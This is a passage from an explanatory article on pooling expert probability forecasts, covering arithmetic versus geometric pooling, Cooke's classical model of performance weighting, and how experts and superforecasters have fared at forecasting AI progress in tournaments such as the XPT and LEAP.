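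Mennen objects that the test is unfair because the evidence also bears on who is the better forecaster. The first expert's beliefs implied a 56% chance of seeing that evidence and the second's implied 24%, so the analyst should now weight them 70 to 30. With those weights, the linear pool also gives 75%.

A third desirable property is that if all the experts consider two steps independent, the steps are also independent in the pooled forecast. The linear pool lacks this property, which has large effects in models that multiply several probabilities.

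### Pooling before or after running the model

An analyst can pool the experts' parameter estimates and run the model once, or run it separately on each expert's estimates and pool the results. Suppose a harm occurs only if three steps all succeed. Expert A gives each step a 0.9 chance of succeeding if the previous one has, and expert B gives each step 0.1.

| Procedure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
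| Average each step, then multiply | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Multiply for each expert, then average | (0.729 + 0.001) / 2 | 0.365 |
| Multiply for each expert, then take the geometric mean of odds | odds of √(2.69 × 0.001) = 0.052 | 0.049 |

The figure of 0.365 is the chance of harm if one of the experts is right about all three steps and nobody knows which expert. If the first step occurs, that is evidence for A, who expected it. The chance that A is right rises from 50% to 90%, so the probability of the second step becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the second step also occurs, the probability of the third is 0.89. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 0.365.

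Averaging each parameter first leaves the probability at 0.5 for every step, even though two successes in a row would be evidence about which expert is right. The resulting 0.125 is the chance of harm if a new coin toss at each step decides whose number is correct. The three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes. One uses all of A's numbers and gives 0.729, one uses all of B's and gives 0.001, and the other six mix the two experts' numbers.

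The geometric mean of odds gives 0.049, a compromise between the two final answers. To reach it, A would have to divide their odds by 52 and B would have to multiply theirs by 52. B's answer of 1 in 1,000 affects this mean much more than it affects an ordinary average, which is why the linear pool's answer is seven times as high. The compromise makes sense if both experts have real evidence about the final outcome, but less so if one of them has misunderstood how AI works.

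The geometric result also depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Pooling each step separately gives a 0.125 probability that all three steps succeed. Applying the logarithmic pool to four outcomes (failure at the first, second or third step, or success) gives 0.061. The linear pool gives 0.365 for the full chain however finely the analyst divides the outcomes, because the pooled probability of an event equals the sum of the pooled probabilities of the outcomes it includes.

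The order of operations matters in the same way when a model draws its parameters at random. Murray and colleagues build risk models from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each tactic succeeds and the damage per successful attack. They run random samples from the experts' distributions through the calculation. Each run of such a model can draw every parameter from one expert's distributions, or it can pick a new expert for each parameter. The second method mixes different experts' answers into a set of estimates that no single expert holds.

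Mixing experts also breaks the correlations between their answers. For the first two steps of the example, the average of the experts' products is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while the product of their averages is 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the covariance, which is positive when experts who give higher answers to one question also tend to give higher answers to the other.

When the covariance is negative, mixing errs in the other direction. If expert A gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and expert B gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both think the overall chance is 0.09, but averaging their parameters first gives 0.25.

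If an expert is unsure how fast AI is improving, that doubt affects their estimate of every step, so sampling each interval independently will usually make the final range too narrow. Sometimes no single expert can estimate every parameter. If a cybersecurity specialist estimates the attack steps and an economist estimates the damage, the analyst has to make an assumption about how their estimates are related.

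Models that do more than multiply have the same problem. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, one expert thinks an institution has a 10% chance of failing each year, and another thinks it has a 0.1% chance. These estimates imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. Averaging the annual probabilities first gives 5.05%, which implies an expected lifetime of about 20 years.

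Averaging thresholds in a timeline model can unintentionally favour one forecaster. The 63-year average of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's thresholds is six doublings above Kokotajlo's and only one below Lifland's, so a model that extrapolates doublings would give a date close to Lifland's.

### The dispute over small probabilities

Arithmetic and geometric pooling differ most when some of the probabilities are very small. This difference was debated at length in 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where many AI forecasters publish, and came up again in 2022 in the discussion of Froolow's analysis of AI risk.

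Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because he thought the linear pool discards information. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider gives it 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Sevilla thought that someone who gives such a low number probably has a reason, and that the pooled forecast should reflect it.

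Mennen replied that this example assumes the insider knows more, in which case the insider should get more weight under any rule. He also denied that extreme numbers always reflect strong evidence. An expert can give one exact sequence of 20 coin flips a probability of about one in a million just by assuming that the coin is fair, whereas an expert who gives it 10% is claiming to know something remarkable. Because log odds have no upper or lower limit, a single careless answer can move a geometric mean by any amount, but it can move an average of many probabilities only slightly.

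One reply to Mennen's post reversed the last point with a lottery example. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like an excellent purchase. Another commenter described a similar case in which the tenth person was right. Nine people guess that a genetic sequence is almost certainly absent from any virus they will catch, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in the virus that causes COVID-19. The two sets of numbers could be identical, so no formula that uses only the numbers can handle both cases correctly.

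People disagree in this way about AI catastrophe. Someone who considers extinction a remote possibility by default will think a 10% estimate is the claim that needs evidence, while someone who expects powerful AI to be dangerous by default will think the same of a 0.01% estimate.

Ord argued for using the arithmetic average of probabilities when making decisions. Suppose a project pays 500 if it succeeds, the alternative pays a certain 10, and two experts put the project's chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic average values the project at about 25 and the geometric mean of odds values it at about 5, so the project is the better choice only under the arithmetic average. If the second expert's estimate fell far enough, the geometric mean would make the project look worthless for any realistic payoff, which Ord considered clearly wrong when the first expert still gave it a 10% chance.

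Neyman connected the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds to two ways of scoring forecasts. Compared with reporting the answer of an expert chosen at random, the linear pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement under the Brier score. The geometric mean of odds does so under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily. For answers of 10% and 50%, the linear pool gives 30% and the geometric mean of odds gives 25%. Neyman suggested that analysts who care about the difference between 1% and 0.01% should use the geometric mean, and that those who would round both to zero may as well use the linear pool.

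Sevilla also tested the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the linear pool. Mennen had suggested that the geometric mean did better only because it usually gives more extreme answers, which helps when a crowd is underconfident. The data largely support him, since the Brier scores were 0.111 and 0.112 when Sevilla extremized the geometric mean and the linear pool, each by the exponent that suited it best.

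Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the pooling rule. It improved the linear pool's score from 0.138 to 0.122, while switching to the geometric mean without those weights improved it only to 0.130. These results are weak evidence about how to combine forecasts of AI catastrophe, because 36% of the Metaculus events happened and the forecasts came from large crowds, typically dozens of people per question.

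The two sides ended the argument closer than their titles suggest. Sevilla accepted the linear pool for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as two accounts of how advanced AI will be built, which is essentially Mennen's case of several models, only one of which is right. For forecasters who have each weighed all the evidence they know of, Sevilla still preferred the geometric mean, or the median when some answers are unreliable.

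Domain experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. The linear pool of these estimates is 3.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 2.5%, so the choice of rule matters little. But the public's median answer to the same question was 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on the format. For those two figures, the linear pool gives 2.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 17,000, which is more than 400 times smaller. Sevilla recommends publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the individual forecasts, which would let readers see when the choice of rule matters this much.

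## Turning past accuracy into weights: the methods and their tests

Performance weighting means giving more weight to people who have been more accurate. Researchers measure that accuracy in two main ways. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, gives each expert a short test on quantities from their own field. The Good Judgment Project instead scored people on many questions about world events over several years.

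### Cooke's classical model

Cooke calls his method the classical model. Analysts have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, how often air traffic controllers make mistakes and whether Asian carp will establish themselves in Lake Erie. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every quantity the analyst wants to know, and for a set of seed questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn.

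The three percentiles divide the possible answers to each seed question into four bins. If an expert is calibrated, the true value falls into the four bins with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Suppose there are N seed questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of the true values that fell into each bin. The expert's test statistic is

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

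where an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, defines the calibration score as the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. This is a p-value, and the analyst looks it up in the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

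Two hypothetical experts each answer 10 seed questions. For Expert A, the four bins contain 0, 5, 5 and 0 of the true values, so T = 20 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 2.1 and the calibration score is about 0.55. For Expert B, they contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so T = 20 × (0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.444) = 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. The table adds two other possible results.

| True values in each bin | Inside the 90% interval | T | Calibration score |
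|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 (expert A) | 10 of 10 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (expert B) | 4 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so Cooke also scores how concentrated the answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this range that an expert's four bins cover, the information score for the question is

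information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the analyst averages it over the seed questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width of the interval, to 45, 50 and 55, raises the score to 1.76. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst can do the same calculation on a logarithmic scale.

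The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided the calibration score reaches a cut-off α:

weight ∝ calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Suppose B's information score is twice A's and both pass the cut-off. B then gets 0.0018 × 2 / (0.55 + 0.0018 × 2), or about 0.7%, of the weight. B would need about 300 times A's information score to get equal weight.

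Real panels show the same imbalance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. The best expert's calibration score was 890,000 times the worst expert's, by geometric mean. Information scores vary far less, so in practice they only separate experts whose calibration is similar.

### The cut-off and the experts it removes

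Cooke includes a cut-off so that experts have no reason to misstate their beliefs. He proved that with a cut-off, experts maximize their expected score in the long run only by giving their true percentiles. The proof does not determine how high the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries different levels, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the level whose pool scores highest.

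This procedure often removes most of the panel. Colson and Cooke found that in 12 of the 33 studies, the weighted combination was identical to the best single expert. Cooke says experts with zero weight are not "rejected", because the remaining experts already capture their information. This is plausible when experts differ mainly in precision, but less so when an excluded expert holds a rival theory, as may happen with a disputed AI parameter. Some analysts set the cut-off low enough for everyone to keep some weight. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) says this is inconsistent with his theory but has worked well.

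Analysts can also calculate the information score separately for each question, so an expert who is unsure about one question and gives a wide interval loses weight only on that question. Analysts use these item weights more often than a single set of weights for the whole study.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published data from 45 studies, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting, but on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method would do on other questions.

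Robert Clemen tested this by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 21% of the time.

Cooke replied with a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split each study's questions into halves, and used each half to set weights for predicting the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of 20 or more wins by chance at 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more. The correct figure is about 0.5%, which is still low. Both figures assume that the 26 comparisons are independent, but the two from each study used the same experts.

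Cooke also argued that Clemen's test is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have been equally accurate, so they get equal weights and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the pool gives tails a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect. Each time, the weights shift towards the expert who gave the missing result the lower probability. Over ten tosses, these shifts lower the probability that the pool gives to the actual results by about 99%. The example uses a simpler weighting rule than Cooke's, so it shows the direction of the bias but not its size in real studies.

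Cooke (2013) recounts in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that several researchers have since split the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues did this most thoroughly in a 2014 study, trying every possible split in 62 studies. Performance weighting won in 45 of them. Its median was also closer to the true value in 74% of 75 million predictions, though the splits overlap so much that the evidence is nearer to 62 independent results than to 75 million. Cooke also describes an earlier experiment that found no significant difference between the medians.

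Colson and Cooke applied Eggstaff's code to their 33 newer studies. With 80% of the seed questions in the training set, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. Its combined score averaged 1.4 times that of equal weighting on the test questions, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

All of this remaining advantage came from narrower distributions. On the test questions, the performance-weighted pool had about twice the information score of the equal-weighted pool but only about 75% of its calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small because calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of 10,000. But an analyst who mainly wants to avoid intervals that miss the truth could choose equal weights from the same results.

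The results also varied between studies. On the test questions, performance weighting scored 7.5 times as high as equal weighting in a study of flight crew errors, but less than half as high in a study of surgical procedures. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted how well performance weighting would do. It did better when the panel's best expert was well calibrated, so a panel needs at least one well-calibrated expert.

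Most of this evidence comes from Cooke's own group or uses its data. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, who removed one question at a time as Clemen had, found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the sample to 40. In an elicitation for a trial of a diagnostic test, Williams and colleagues found that the two methods scored almost the same on two of three measures. Performance weighting did much better on the third, the squared distance between the median and the truth (14.7 against 26.6), but the study had only three experts and ten seed questions. In economics, too, weights estimated from past forecasting errors often fail to beat a simple average.

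Equal-weighted linear pools had a calibration score below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke report that quantile averaging scored below 0.05 in 18 of them. This supports the view that the linear pool's extra width helps offset overconfidence.

### How much ten questions can measure

Panels usually answer few seed questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined 45 published studies that used between 7 and 21 seed questions, with a median of 10. Cooke says that removing one of 10 questions often changes the pool's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

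Chance alone can give equally good experts very different weights. If an expert is calibrated, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose two calibrated experts have equal information scores and independent calibration scores. One of them will get at least twice the other's weight half the time, and at least ten times the other's weight one time in ten. More seed questions would not fix this, because a calibrated expert's p-value would vary just as much.

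More questions help separate calibrated experts from uncalibrated ones, but Williams and colleagues cite Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's calculation that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

The choice of seed questions can also decide which experts get any weight. In the diagnostic-test study, six of the ten seed questions asked for percentages and four asked for a number of patients per 100,000. One of the three experts gave answers to those four that differed greatly from the others' and received zero weight. Without those four questions, the same expert would have had the highest weight, 0.45. The expert may have known as much medicine as the others but had trouble with the scale.

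Ten questions are still enough to identify someone like expert B, and such people are common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. A short test can therefore reduce the influence of badly overconfident experts, but it gives little basis for ranking the good ones.

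### Seed questions that share a cause

The calibration score treats the seed questions as independent. In one of the studies Calleo examined, eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If violence rose unexpectedly around the world, a calibrated expert's estimates could be too low on all eight, and the formula would count this as eight separate errors.

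Calleo simulated calibrated experts answering questions that shared a cause. About 5% of the experts should have scored below 0.05, but 14% did with ten questions and fairly strong dependence, and 68% did with 100 questions. Adding related questions makes these low scores more common because the formula counts each question as new evidence.

One correction replaces the number of seed questions with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. In three studies of political violence, conflict and the oil market, Calleo estimated that sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend on which questions the analyst treats as related. For the 21 questions on political violence, other reasonable choices gave estimates between 8 and 15.

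Suppose the ten questions in the earlier example provided only as much evidence as six independent ones. Multiplying each T by 6/10 gives 1.3 for expert A and 9.0 for expert B, and their calibration scores rise to 0.74 and 0.03. If B again has twice A's information score, B's weight rises from 0.7% to about 7%. A still ranks above B, but the evidence against B is weaker.

The correction did not improve the simulated forecasts, and in some cases made them slightly worse. A score that penalizes every expert too heavily still takes the most weight from the worst ones. The cut-off made a bigger difference. Without one, performance weighting reduced the average error on new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weighting. With the cut-off chosen in the usual way, the change ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. The experts were simulated, but the result supports the analysts who prefer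 to leave everyone some weight.

### The Good Judgment Project's weights

The Good Judgment Project had far more data on each person than ten seed questions provide. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied over 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. Differences in accuracy persisted throughout that period. The more accurate participants tended to have greater cognitive ability and political knowledge and to be more open-minded. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often.

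The project tried to improve forecasts before combining them. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers and colleagues tested training in probability, teamwork and "tracking", which meant putting superforecasters into elite teams. All three improved calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Welton Chang and colleagues later found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. The benefit of tracking is harder to interpret because its participants were selected for accuracy and had unusually good teammates.

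In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the markets after the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records and extremized the result. Because this comparison tested the three adjustments together, performance weighting accounts for only part of the teams' advantage.

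A weight based on past accuracy and frequency of updating can take the form

weight ∝ (past accuracy)^γ × (number of updates)^δ

where the analyst chooses γ and δ by testing them on resolved questions. Suppose four people forecast the same event. The first says 80%, has been 1.5 times as accurate as the others by some measure, and updates four times as often. The second and third say 60% and 50%. The fourth said 20% three months ago and has not returned. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the forecast changes as follows.

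| Step | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Average all four | 52.5% |
| Drop the old forecast | 63.3% |
| Weight by past accuracy | 65.7% |
| Weight by updating as well | 70.0% |
| Extremize with an exponent of 2 | 84.5% |

The size of each step depends on the numbers used. Here, weighting by accuracy has the smallest effect because the most accurate person's forecast already had a third of the weight in the average and gained only moderately more.

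Frequent updating is a sign of effort and attention, but it also directly improves a forecaster's score. The tournament averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days that a question was open. Suppose two people both say 50% on a question that stays open for 100 days. Halfway through, news makes the event nearly certain, and only the first person notices and moves to 95%. If the event happens, the first scores 0.126 and the second 0.25, although neither had more foresight at the start.

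This advantage disappears for someone who estimates an AI parameter once, decades before anyone can check it. But superforecasters' accuracy did not come only from following the news. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before a question resolved than other participants were at 100 days. That is good evidence of foresight over a year or so, but it doesn't show how much remains over twenty years.

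### Brier scores and calibration scores can disagree

Cooke and the Good Judgment Project also measured different kinds of accuracy. Cooke imagines two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using every level from 5% to 95% equally often. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on days given more.

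The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated first forecaster (0.08 against 0.17), because the second forecaster's probabilities were always on the right side of 50%. Someone who knew the second forecaster's record could read "55%" as "certain" and be right every time, but without that knowledge they would be safer taking the first forecaster's probabilities at face value.

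Calibration matters most if an analyst plans to feed an expert's 80% interval directly into an AI forecasting model. A Brier score is more useful for choosing people who can tell which of several outcomes will happen, especially if the analyst has enough of their past forecasts to correct their calibration.

### Weighting people by what they add

Someone can be accurate and still add little to a group that already knows the same things. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed measuring a person's contribution by how much the group's average score would worsen without that person's forecasts. They then drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest according to their contributions.

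Suppose three people forecast two events, both of which happen.

| Forecaster | First event | Second event | Own Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 0.185 | 0.002 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 0.185 | 0.002 |
| C | 30% | 90% | 0.250 | 0.046 |

The simple average of all three has a Brier score of 0.139. Removing C worsens the score to 0.185, while removing A worsens it only to 0.141. C contributes the most despite having the worst individual score, because C did well on the event that the others got wrong.

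In this example, C would get about 91% of the weight, which is far too much to base on two events. The method also underrates A and B because each seems dispensable when the other gives the same answers, but removing both would worsen the score to 0.250. These problems shrink with a long record and a large crowd. Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, and it beat both equal weighting and weights based on each person's own accuracy. They found a similar result with economic forecasts from a European Central Bank survey.

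One way contribution weighting suits AI forecasting is that it can credit people with different information, who may improve the group forecast more than their own scores suggest because AI forecasters share so many sources. But it takes many resolved questions to tell useful disagreement from luck.

### Seed questions for an AI parameter

A good seed question resembles the parameter it stands for. Williams and colleagues classify seed questions by whether they concern the future or the past, and by whether they come from the expert's own field or a neighbouring one. Questions about the future of the expert's own field are best but hardest to write.

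Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, used seed questions to set a model's parameters. They interviewed eight experts about how steel moved through the US economy in 2012, for example what fraction of one stage's output went to the next. They suggest, as an example of a suitable seed question, asking what fraction of US pig iron Indiana consumed in a certain period. Like the parameters, the answer is a fraction of a material flow, and a government agency publishes it.

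In AI forecasting, the analyst could draw on several sources.

| Possible seed question | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next model's score on a named benchmark | Has a clear answer within months | Scores cannot exceed 100%, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others |
| METR's estimate of that model's time horizon | Uses the same unit as some timeline parameters | The measurement error can be larger than the expert's interval |
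| Compute used to train a model | Bears on models that link progress to computing power | Companies often keep it secret, so the answer may itself be an estimate |
| Price of reaching a fixed level of performance | Companies publish prices | Prices reflect competition as well as technical progress |

Whether these questions are useful depends on the parameter. Someone estimating how fast time horizons will double could first forecast METR's results for the next year. For coding uplift, a suitable seed would be the result of a controlled trial that has finished but not yet been published. Each seed measures almost the same quantity as its parameter. No comparable seed exists for the time horizon needed to automate coding. An analyst could ask how capable translation software was when firms began to cut back on human translators, but that question comes from a neighbouring field and is itself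 hard to define.

The experts must also not know the answers. Staff at an AI company may have seen an unreleased model's benchmark scores, and a seed question about those scores would then measure their access to information more than their judgement. The analyst could ask them about other companies' models instead.

Seed questions are likely to be strongly dependent on one another. Calleo shows that if every pair has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, a set of any size is worth at most about 15 independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives a limit of about seven. Twenty benchmark scores for one new model could easily be that closely related, so an analyst would do better to spread the questions over different companies, years and kinds of measurement.

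In the terms of Cooke's method, a superforecaster's record is a very large set of seed questions from neighbouring fields. It measures skill more reliably than a small set built from AI measurements would, but the small set would be more relevant. Neither directly tests how well someone estimates the parameter itself. Researchers testing Cooke's method could rarely observe the quantities the studies were meant to estimate, so they used performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others.

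AI seed questions would probably be most useful for checking how wide people's intervals should be. If an expert's 80% intervals for next year's benchmark scores contain the truth only half the time, her interval for a parameter decades away is probably also too narrow. The same test is much weaker evidence of whether she has the right theory of long-run progress. When rival theories give very different answers for a parameter, an analyst who uses seed-based weights should therefore avoid a cut-off that gives low scorers no weight, since it could remove a theory whose only supporter misjudged a few benchmark scores.

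## Who has been right about AI, and whether it bears on the long run

In 2022 domain experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about AI, and enough of those questions have resolved to compare the two groups. Forecasting records that cover decades are much rarer, and the best one is about nuclear weapons and national borders.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts, though other accounts reverse the two numbers. Most of the experts worked in universities, research laboratories and think tanks, and only some specialised in AI.

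*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, describes how participants made them. They first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated and revised their forecasts again. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates.

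By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Language models scored far higher than expected on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

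| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts thought these outcomes about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did, but neither group thought any of them more likely than not. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so both groups made their forecasts before most people had used a language model.

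The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts' median forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

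Perhaps the experts expected faster technological change in general, which helped their forecasts on AI and hurt them on climate. Or perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about whatever technology they study. Either way, their AI forecasts may have been better partly because they were optimistic about technology in general and AI happened to advance quickly.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, much more than choosing one group over the other would have.

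However, individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. If an event does not happen, the no-change rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while someone who sensibly gave it a 5% chance gets a slightly worse 0.0025. The no-change rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

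### How much four AI outcomes can prove

If each group were a single forecaster and the four AI outcomes were independent, a modeller could work out how far these results should shift trust towards the experts on AI by multiplying the probabilities in each column. The experts' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, so the results would favour the experts by 65 to 1.

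But the four outcomes were not independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the typical ratio for one question, only 2.8 to 1, is a better guide. A modeller who started out trusting the superforecasters three times as much as the experts would then end up trusting both groups about equally. The true strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these figures, probably much nearer the lower one.

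Earlier forecasts of AI benchmark scores, which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, support the same conclusion. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The superforecasters, who worked through the forecasting company Hypermind, were the furthest off. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

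The Metaculus result makes it harder to simply rank experts above superforecasters, because anyone can join the site, and people who choose to forecast AI questions may follow the field closely without working in it. Steinhardt's record overlaps with the XPT's, since both include the MATH benchmark and were affected by the same run of unexpectedly good models. It therefore adds less evidence than a new set of questions on another subject would.

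### LEAP's forecasts since 2025

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its expert panel, about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a collection of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

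The forecast did miss, but the relevant set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 later solved five, including two that none of those four had solved. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. Luck is more likely than that figure implies, because a record score is the best of several models' attempts. Even so, the experts had expected this score to take five years.

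A quarter of the superforecasters thought the best score would be at least 60% by 2030, so not all of them expected slow progress. On METR's 80% time horizon, LEAP's superforecasters expected faster progress than its experts, the opposite of the pattern in the XPT. LEAP's panellists also made their forecasts after three years of rapid progress that the XPT's participants had not seen, so the XPT group's error may be weak evidence of how superforecasters forecast AI now.

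### AI 2027 and errors in the other direction

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then surpass humans. The group has since compared the scenario with events on several measures. In August 2026 it estimated that real progress was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At 75%, progress that takes twelve months in the scenario would take about sixteen.

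The group thought the scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up well. It considered the next section mostly wrong, because China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power a top national priority as the scenario described. The biggest numerical error was in how much attention the public pays to AI.

The scenario's own authors assigned these grades and chose the measures. They dropped some older predictions from the latest comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. One measure looks especially slow because the group now thinks AI was speeding up research less in 2025 than the scenario had assumed, so the error is in the starting point as well as the pace.

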